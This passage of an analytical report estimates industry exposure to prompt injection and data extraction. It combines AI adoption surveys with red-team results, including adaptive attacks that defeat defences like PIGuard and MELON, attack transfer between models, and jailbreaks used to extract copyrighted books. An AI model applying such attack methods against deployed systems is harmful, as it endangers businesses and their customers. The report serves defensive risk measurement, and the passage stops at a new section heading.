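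One compromise is to compare the same function across industries, such as customer service in retail and in banking. The US Census Bureau collected some data for this from November 2025 to February 2026, when it asked businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, including customer service and human resources. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded. If 18% of them used AI, as in the country as a whole, there were about 21,000 users, or roughly 1,100 on average in each of 19 sectors. If one in twenty of those users reported a given function, that would be about 55 businesses per sector, which is enough for a rough estimate but not for ranking sectors with similar rates.

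### Adoption by industry

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most frequent official source. It samples about 1.2 million US nonfarm businesses with employees, and each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10%, so the results could be biased if businesses that use AI are more or less willing to reply than others.

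The table shows the results for the collection period that ended on 3 May 2026. The health care figure is from Kent Applied, and the others are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Sector | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Information (including software, broadcasting and telecoms) | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% |
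| All sectors | 19.8% |
| Retail | about 14% |

Adoption has since risen to 25.3% in health care and 25.0% across all businesses, according to Kent Applied's latest figures, which cover the two weeks to 1 November 2026. A gap that small means little, because health care's figure had jumped from 24.8% to 27.6% between two consecutive surveys in the autumn. In the steadier 12-week averages, health care's lead over all businesses shrank from 2.9 percentage points at the start of the year-long series to 1.8 points by early October.

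The Bureau's question covers much more than LLMs. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed this to "in any of its business functions", and listed machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition among its examples of AI. A bank could therefore answer yes because it uses a fraud-detection model that doesn't process text. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30% under the new wording by February 2026, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect real growth in AI use, but nobody can tell how much.

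In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one survey, while the share answering yes barely moved. The Bureau hasn't explained the rise. An analyst should not compare one industry's figure from before the change with another's from after it.

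Counting businesses equally also understates AI use in industries with a few very large employers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of businesses used AI, but the share was 32% when businesses were weighted by number of employees. Among very large businesses in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%.

Each year Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys firms with at least ten staff. The share using AI reached 20% in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat also counts the use of particular AI technologies, which makes its survey more useful for studying LLMs. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8% of firms did. Some of the growth could come from a broader definition, because the 2025 survey added a category for generating images,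 video and audio, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes.

DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) lists 50 groupings of industries for which Eurostat publishes these figures. The survey leaves out finance and health care, two of the industries where an attack could do the most harm. A review by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, does include finance. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) that adoption was highest in information technology, professional services and finance, and low in construction, transport, warehousing, hotels and restaurants. This ranking broadly matches the American one.

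### Why surveys disagree about the level

Other surveys find far more AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey by the investment bank Goldman Sachs of graduates of its training programme for small businesses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

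| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with ten or more staff | Use of listed AI technologies | 20% |
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
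| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 programme graduates | The owner's business uses AI | 86% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for AI use. Some businesses pay for software they don't use, but probably not enough of them to explain the gap, so the two figures most likely describe different populations of businesses.

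Comparing McKinsey's figure for banks with the Census Bureau's figure for shops would therefore be a mistake. Even within one survey, the order of industries is more trustworthy than the levels. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) offers some support for this. In a 2024 European survey, interviewers asked workers whether they used AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with examples that pointed towards LLMs. Workers' answers closely tracked what firms reported, with a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country. Some of that correlation must come from differences between countries, since AI use ranges from 5.2% of firms in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The agreement about industries alone could be weaker.

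### What people use the models for

Data on tasks give a better idea of the kind of text a model reads. Bonney and colleagues found that writing or editing was the most common use of generative AI by workers (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). An attacker has little opportunity when somebody drafts a memo from their own notes, but has more when somebody uses a model to search the web or summarise a supplier's contract, because those tasks put an outsider's words into the context. The figures for searching and analysing documents therefore give some indication of how often models read outsiders' text, though some of the documents will have come from colleagues.

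Businesses using AI applied it most often to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production and distribution were among the least common uses. A factory's most exposed deployment may therefore be in its sales office, and a ranking based only on AI used on the production line would miss it.

Records of actual use don't depend on respondents' memories. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) analysed accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, up to March 2026. One of their samples covered over 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. Workers across job functions and levels of seniority used the product, and early-career workers used it especially intensely. Their tasks included writing, technical work, communication and combining information from several sources. All three researchers are affiliated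 with OpenAI, and the records cover only OpenAI's customers. The records also don't show what those customers' other AI tools have permission to do.

The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) finds that generative AI use among workers is highest in finance and professional services and is growing fastest in manufacturing.

### The public sector, and a misread percentage

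The Census survey covers businesses, so data on government has to come from another source. In the summer of 2025, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 51 chief information officers (CIOs) of US states and territories for *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025). Of these, 82% said that employees in their own organisation used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

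The 82% is a share of CIOs. A CIO counts as a yes whether one person in the office uses ChatGPT or the whole staff does. The question also covers only the CIO's organisation, typically the state's central IT department, and leaves out the agencies that run prisons or pay benefits. NASCIO's own *Beyond Generation* (2026) later misreported the result as 82% of employees, which would make exposure look much greater than the survey can show.

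*Beyond Generation* is more useful on how much authority a model has. It describes five phases a state might pass through. In the first, the model drafts text, and in the second it can also keep track of a conversation or consult an agency's documents, but people still take all the actions. In the third, the model takes limited actions itself, such as filing a help ticket. In the fourth it carries work through several steps and systems, and in the fifth it starts work before anyone asks. The third phase is the important change for prompt injection, because an attacker's text may then cause an action without a person carrying it out. A state may reach that phase by giving an existing tool more responsibility, as NASCIO points out, in which case an adoption survey would show no change.

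Eight states told NASCIO they had some agentic tools in production. Fullstory, a software company, summarises surveys of businesses in *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). It reports that about two in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents, and that the share was 40% at organisations with revenue above \$1 billion. Goldman Sachs found in a survey of small businesses that 18% of those using AI used agents, as The Tribune reports in *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

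None of these figures measures how many agents have *write access*, meaning permission to change data or systems. A simple customer-service bot may have it in order to issue refunds, while an agent that searches the web all day and writes a report may not. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) comes closer by measuring AI that performs tasks within a company's business processes, though such tasks can still be read-only. This "deep" adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025 among these large American companies, far below the rates for any use of AI.

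### What an adoption rate leaves out

Employees often use tools their employer hasn't approved or doesn't know about. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of businesses, but only 18% of businesses reported using it in a business function. In at least 5% of businesses, then, workers used AI although the business reported none. Among the small businesses using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of owners had no formal policy on employees' use, and 54% used AI features built into other software, such as accounting packages. Employees may not notice such features when they run in the background.

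Adoption rates are also a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. An automated assistant at another firm that counts as an adopter might read thousands of customer emails in that time.

An adoption rate also doesn't show who can send text to the model or what the model can do in response. It counts an assistant that drafts slogans the same as one that pays invoices from emailed instructions.

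### A simple measure of exposure

A rough measure that includes these last two points is

$$E = N \times u \times a$$

where *N* is the number of deployments in an industry, *u* is the share that read untrusted content (text that outsiders can write or alter), and *a* is the share *of those* that can change, send or spend something without a person's approval. Replying to an outsider counts as sending if the deployment can also read private data, since the reply could leak it. *E* is then the number of deployments in which an outsider's text could lead directly to harm.

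The table applies the measure to two imaginary industries of 10,000 businesses each. The adoption rates are close to the Census figures for finance and retail, and every other input is invented for illustration.

| | Finance | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share using AI | 34% | 14% |
| Deployments per business using AI | 5 | 2 |
| Deployments (*N*) | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| Share reading untrusted content (*u*) | 40% | 80% |
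| Share of those able to act (*a*) | 10% | 50% |
| Exposed deployments (*E*) | 680 | 1,120 |

Finance has six times as many deployments, but retail has more exposed ones, because most retail deployments in this example deal with customers and half of those can issue refunds or change orders by themselves. The result depends heavily on *a*. If 17% of the financial deployments that read untrusted content could act, instead of 10%, finance would have more exposed deployments than retail. No survey described here measures that share for any industry.

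A useful survey would have to ask whether the same deployment both reads untrusted content and can act without approval. Suppose a survey asked about the two properties separately and found that, of all financial deployments, 40% read untrusted content and 15% could act without approval. Multiplying these shares gives 6%, or 1,020 exposed deployments, but that is right only if the two properties are unrelated. The true number could be zero if banks are careful never to combine them, or 2,550 if every deployment that can act without approval also reads untrusted content.

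The measure also gives equal weight to a deployment that reads ten messages a day and one that reads a million. An analyst with usage logs can replace *N* with the number of texts processed and *u* with the share that come from outsiders. Because *a* already reflects authority, the analyst should estimate average harm only for deployments that can act, to avoid counting authority twice.

State governments may be the easiest place to start collecting such data, since 84% of the CIOs in NASCIO's survey said their states inventory and document uses of generative AI. Adding two columns to those inventories, recording who can write the tool's input and what the tool may do without approval, would provide most of the data for the measure.

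## Controlled tests of prompt injection: measuring how hard an attack is

A count of exposed deployments shows where an outsider's text could do harm, but not how often an attack would work. If one malicious message in 1,000 works on shops' assistants and one in ten works on banks' assistants, banks could suffer more successful attacks with far fewer deployments. Researchers measure attack difficulty through *red-team* studies, in which they attack LLM applications with permission.

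### How a test works

Suppose testers want to know how hard the clinic's patient-message assistant is to attack. They give it an ordinary *task*, such as summarising the morning's messages. One message holds the *injected content*, and the attacker's *goal* is to change another patient's telephone number. The *success criterion* is that the number has changed, which a program checks afterwards. The *attempt budget* is 100 messages, after which the testers stop. Changing any of these five elements can change the attack success rate.

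The task determines how the model encounters the attacker's text and what it can do next. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards.

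The injected content can come from a fixed list of known attacks, which makes the test *static*, or from an *adaptive* attacker, who revises the text after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools such as email and chat. A standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but a program that kept revising its text eventually succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

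The attacker's goal affects how hard an attack is, because models refuse some things more reliably than others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people typing directly to an agent got it to leak private information in 7.8% of sessions and to take a forbidden action in 4.2%.

A stricter definition of success gives a lower success rate. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which a text won only if the agent carried out both the attacker's task and the user's, but their main results count only the attacker's task. The stricter rule suits attacks that work only if the user notices nothing. A loose criterion can reward attacks that achieve nothing. For example, one attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text.

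The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than any other factor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Claude model on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

Even when all five are fixed, the rate depends on what the researchers divide by. In the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The researchers divided by sessions, each of which could include several attempts, and got 12.7%. They also report that competitors broke every model on every target behaviour, which is 100% of the pairs of model and behaviour. An analyst who used 3.4% for banks and 100% for hospitals would find a large difference even if their systems were identical.

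### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. An attacker fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, this gives 63%. An attack that nearly always fails will probably work on somebody patient.

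But the formula needs the success rate for a particular target, and researchers usually publish an average over many targets. Suppose half the targets are immune and the other half have a success rate of 2%. The average is still 1%, but repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts from that average.

| Attempts on each target | Targets broken if all have *p* = 1% | Targets broken if half are immune and half have *p* = 2% |
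|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The same thing happens whenever some targets are easier to attack than others, because extra attempts add little against an easy target once the attacker has probably succeeded, and nothing against an immune one.

Real results show the effect. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, contains a more extreme case. An attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. The formula would predict success in about nine scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only one, where about 15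 of the 200 attempts (7.5%) worked.

A short test can overstate how well a defence resists an adaptive attacker, because later attempts benefit from earlier failures. When Nasr and colleagues trained a program to attack a defence called Data Sentinel, the program did badly at first, then improved dramatically after finding a few texts that partly worked. Stopping the test early would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Success rates at several attempt budgets, broken down by scenario, are therefore much more useful than a single average.

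### What an attack costs

If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. At \$1 an attempt and a success rate of 1%, that is \$100. Attackers also have to prepare, for example by learning how an application works and writing a text to fool it. If preparation costs *F* and the attacker then makes *n* attempts, total cost divided by expected successes is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F + nc}{np}$$

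Suppose preparation costs \$2,000, each attempt costs 10 cents and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts pays \$2,100 per success. With a million attempts, the cost per success falls to \$102. An industry in which thousands of businesses use the same assistant may therefore be much cheaper to attack than one in which every business builds its own, even if the success rates are equal.

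An attack can also cost less per success if the attacker is able to switch targets. For the mixed targets in the table above, at \$1 an attempt with no preparation, an attacker who gives up on each target after ten attempts pays about \$105 per success. One who gives up after 100 pays about \$165, because they spend more on immune targets. A thief who wants refunds from any shop can switch quickly, but someone who wants a politician's medical records has to attack a particular hospital, and more attempts won't help if its assistant is immune.

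Success rates leave out much of what an attack requires, but product certification has an established way to measure it. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates the *attack potential* an attacker needs. EURO-MILS, a European project on secure systems, lists five factors that evaluators score: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, the general method gives up to 19 points for time (over six months), 11 for knowledge (critical secrets), 10 for a difficult window of opportunity and 8 for expertise (several kinds of expert).

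The invented example below applies the factors to two assistants that might have the same success rate per attempt.

| Factor | Shop's off-the-shelf refund assistant | Bank's own payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few days | Several months |
| Expertise | Some practice with chatbots | Experience with LLMs and payment systems |
| Knowledge | The supplier's public manual | Internal documents |
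| Opportunity | Unlimited practice on a trial account | A few messages before the bank notices |
| Equipment | A laptop | A laptop and a paid service for automated attacks |

Smartcard evaluators rate how hard an attack is to *identify* separately from how hard it is to *exploit*, then add the two ratings together (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). An attack that took experts months to find may be easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script, and for prompt injection the script may be a paragraph of text. For comparing industries, it would be better to keep the two ratings separate, because an industry with many identical deployments suffers more from attacks that are hard to find but easy to repeat.

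Attack-potential points are another ordinal score, so they are most useful as a list of conditions to record beside a success rate.

### The 2025 agent competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran the competition that Zou and colleagues describe. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for \$171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments.

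One agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions were never to look up anyone but the current user, and competitors had to make it reveal someone else's record. The main defences were rules like this one and the models' safety training. Competitors saw the agent's responses immediately, so they could adapt, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each attempt, and human experts handled appeals.

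Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Forbidden actions were the hardest goal for direct attackers, at 4.2%, but the easiest for indirect ones, at 36.8%. The scenarios differed between the two routes, so the route may not explain the whole gap. Still, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's tests of a later model. If the pattern holds generally, a business that uses a model to process outsiders' documents is easier to attack than one that uses the same model only for chat.

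Zou and colleagues also tested whether attacks found on one model worked on the others. Attacks that worked against the more robust models tended to work against weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One text, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 58% of the target behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against one industry's assistants and reuse it in another with little extra work.

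The competition is less reliable for ranking models. Its organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after competitors had practised for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Similarly, if testers attacked ten banks and then ten hospitals, the hospitals might seem easier to attack because the testers had had more practice.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks to make the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. A single attack from the set broke 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates are higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. They show what an attacker can do with a good collection of other people's attacks, and using such a collection need not take much skill.

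### Attacks adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used automated attacks and a competition that drew more than 500 people and offered \$20,000 in prizes. They chose or adjusted their attacks for each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

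In one automated search method, an LLM proposed new attack texts, the researchers' program tried them on the defended agent, and another LLM graded the results to guide the next proposals. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows some results for two models. PIGuard is a separate program that screens incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls.

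| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

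The static attack scores 0% in five of the six rows, so its results don't distinguish them, while the adaptive search shows clear differences. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence was roughly as hard to attack as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, and it completed far more of its ordinary tasks.

The median number of attempts excludes scenarios that the search never broke, so it can understate how hard an attack is. For GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the median is 82 among the scenarios that the search broke. But slightly more than half of all scenarios survived all 800 attempts, so the median over all scenarios is above 800.

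Knowledge of the defence also raised the success rate. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. The Common Criteria's knowledge factor covers this effect, though secrecy gave only modest protection here.

As a group, people were still better attackers than the search. Together, the competitors broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69%. But there were hundreds of competitors, and the search had only one run at each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

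Success rates per human attempt are much harder to interpret. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with an injection detector called PromptGuard. The rate was probably higher because different people took part or put in different amounts of effort, not because the detector helped the attackers. The prizes also rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

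Nasr and colleagues don't show that every deployment is easy to attack. They tested whether attackers with ample computing power could break each defence, not how hard that would be. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the study's scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but an industry with many routine tasks might be able to use them widely.

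### System cards in 2026

The Claude Opus 5 card reports tests of the model in three kinds of work. The table gives results with extended reasoning switched on. Each cell shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed in brackets by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 | 129 |
| Attempts on each | 200 | 200 | 10 |
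| Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Opus 5, no added safeguards | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |
| Opus 5, with safeguards | 0.18% (4) | 0.25% (1) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards for coding and computer use were *probes*, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic added a program that blocks dangerous tool calls.

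The tests differed in how far the attackers could adapt. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. In the computer-use test, Shade could optimise its attacks directly against the test scenarios. In the coding test, it had practised on the same scenarios but with earlier models, so Opus 5 might do worse against an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself. The browsing attacks came from professional red-teamers.

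None of the 1,290 browsing attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.2% would still be consistent with that result. Even a rate that low can matter because, according to the card, one malicious text on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page. At a rate of 0.1%, a page read by a million agents would compromise 1,000 of them.

To compare models from different developers, Anthropic used the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, written by people in a competition. The attackers adapted their texts during the competition, but not to the models Anthropic later tested.

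| Model | Broken within one attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through public services that may have included such safeguards. If anything, this difference would favour the competitors. However, Anthropic chose which benchmark to publish, so figures from an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence.

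A model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another, and even the ranking of two models can change with the task. On the IPI benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. In the browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. An analyst therefore cannot give every bank a low difficulty score just because banks tend to use a particular model.

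### From the test to an industry

These tests are good evidence about relative difficulty when only the deployment differs. If the same attackers, with the same goal and budget, succeed against a bank's assistant in 5% of scenarios and a hospital's in 20%, the hospital's is probably easier to attack for that goal. But the scenarios need to come from each organisation's real work. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic, so their results are weak evidence about banks in particular.

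The absolute rates are harder to apply to real attacks. Anthropic notes that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. The browsing test also used only scenarios in which the model was sure to see the malicious text. In practice, a hidden instruction may be on a page that no agent ever opens.

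None of the tests measures how often attacks happen in practice. The competitors made 1.8 million attempts because the organisers offered prizes, so that count can't be used to estimate how many people are trying to attack a pharmacy's assistant. Frequency can reverse a ranking based on difficulty. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on a shop's assistant succeed and 5% of attacks on a hospital's do. An attack on the hospital's assistant is ten times as likely to succeed, but if the shop faces 10,000 attacks a year and the hospital 100, the shop suffers 50 successful attacks and the hospital five.

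### How quickly a score expires

In the ART benchmark, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2025, a single attack broke at least 20% of target behaviours on the models they tested. By the following year, single attempts on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of that model's system card. The later test covered 19 scenarios instead of 44, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the fall is very large. Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART results because its models do too well for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

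The ART result doesn't mean prompt injection has become almost impossible, because ART is a fixed set of attacks and Opus 4.8 still failed on nearly a third of browsing attempts when it had no safeguards.

A score can also change while the model stays the same. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, 7.6% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Attackers also improve. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in its coding test, but 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. The newer model may be less resistant, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

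The comparison of Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July 2026, and OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model, on 3 September. Businesses don't all upgrade at once, so an old score may still describe some of them. Suppose a bank tested its assistant in February on Opus 4.8's predecessor, and a hospital tested its own in August on Opus 5. If the hospital's assistant was harder to attack, the newer model could explain the whole difference. To compare the two, testers would need to attack both current assistants in the same month, and repeat the test whenever either organisation changed its model, safeguards or tools.

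## Controlled tests of data extraction: what can be recovered, and at what cost

A prompt injection test usually has a yes-or-no result, such as whether the attack changed a patient's telephone number. A data extraction test also has to measure how much data the attacker recovered and whether it was genuine. The result depends heavily on the source of the data, which can be text the model memorised in training, documents the application supplied while running, or the hidden instructions in the system prompt.

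| Source of the data | What the attacker needs | Who holds data worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Text memorised in training | Access to the model, and usually part of the text or some facts about the person in it | Health providers that train models on patients' notes; publishers whose books are in general training data |
| Documents supplied at run time | A way to question the application, or to plant text it will read | Hospitals, banks, law firms, operators of infrastructure |
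| System prompt | A way to question the application | Any business that puts passwords or confidential rules there |

The last column is mostly common sense, because the studies below don't compare what different industries' data would be worth to a thief.

### How many samples an extraction takes

An LLM usually picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, defined a measure that accounts for this. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and calculates the probability *q* that it continues with exactly the next 50. This takes only one run of the model, because *q* is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the 50 correct tokens. If each of those probabilities is about 87%,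 *q* is about 0.001.

As with repeated injection attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To recover the text with probability *p*, an attacker therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.9, this gives 2,301.4, so the attacker needs 2,302 samples. If a business limits each user to 100 queries a day, collecting them from one account would take about three weeks.

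The older standard test ran the model once, taking the most probable token at every step. Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, that were in the training data of some open research models. One of these models, Pythia 2.8B, reproduced 1.3% of the emails in the older test but up to 9.04% with enough samples in the newer one. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the older test, but GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of samples in the newer one. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) have since adopted the newer measure.

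The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the attacker has the text just before the target. It doesn't account for whether the attacker can recognise a correct output. On average, only 2.3 of the 2,302 samples will be correct, so an attacker who can't recognise them and picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as drawing a single sample.

Hayes and colleagues argue that attackers can often check outputs such as phone numbers and credit card numbers against other sources. A diagnosis is much harder to check, unless the model outputs the correct one more often than any wrong one. The same value of *q* can therefore mean a greater risk for a bank's card numbers than for a hospital's notes.

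With enough samples, a model will also produce short secrets by luck. A model that has memorised nothing and outputs four-digit codes at random has a 90% chance of producing a given code within 23,025 samples. To check whether luck explained their results, Hayes and colleagues also tested Pythia 2.8B on emails that weren't in its training data. After 500,000 queries, 0.3% of these emails met the 90% standard, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

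### Books from commercial models

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training data, but the longest passage was just over 4,000 characters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if it did. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them by automatically trying random variations of the request.

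The table shows the best run for each model on the first Harry Potter book. A passage counted only if it matched the book nearly word for word for at least 100 words. The cost covers the requests to continue but not the jailbreak.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | \$119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | \$2.44 | None needed |
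| Grok 3 | 70.3% | \$8.16 | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | \$1.37 | 5,179 |

These runs show what was possible, not what an attacker should expect. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so they warn against ranking the models by these results. The full cost of a successful extraction would include the failed runs and the search for good settings. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and extraction failed at the first step for all four models.

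The experiment is little help in estimating the risk to a shop or bank that pays to use a commercial model. The books were already public, and extracting them mainly harms their authors and publishers, whether or not they use LLMs. The attack can't recover a bank's customer files unless somebody has trained a model on them.

### Patient records in a model's training data

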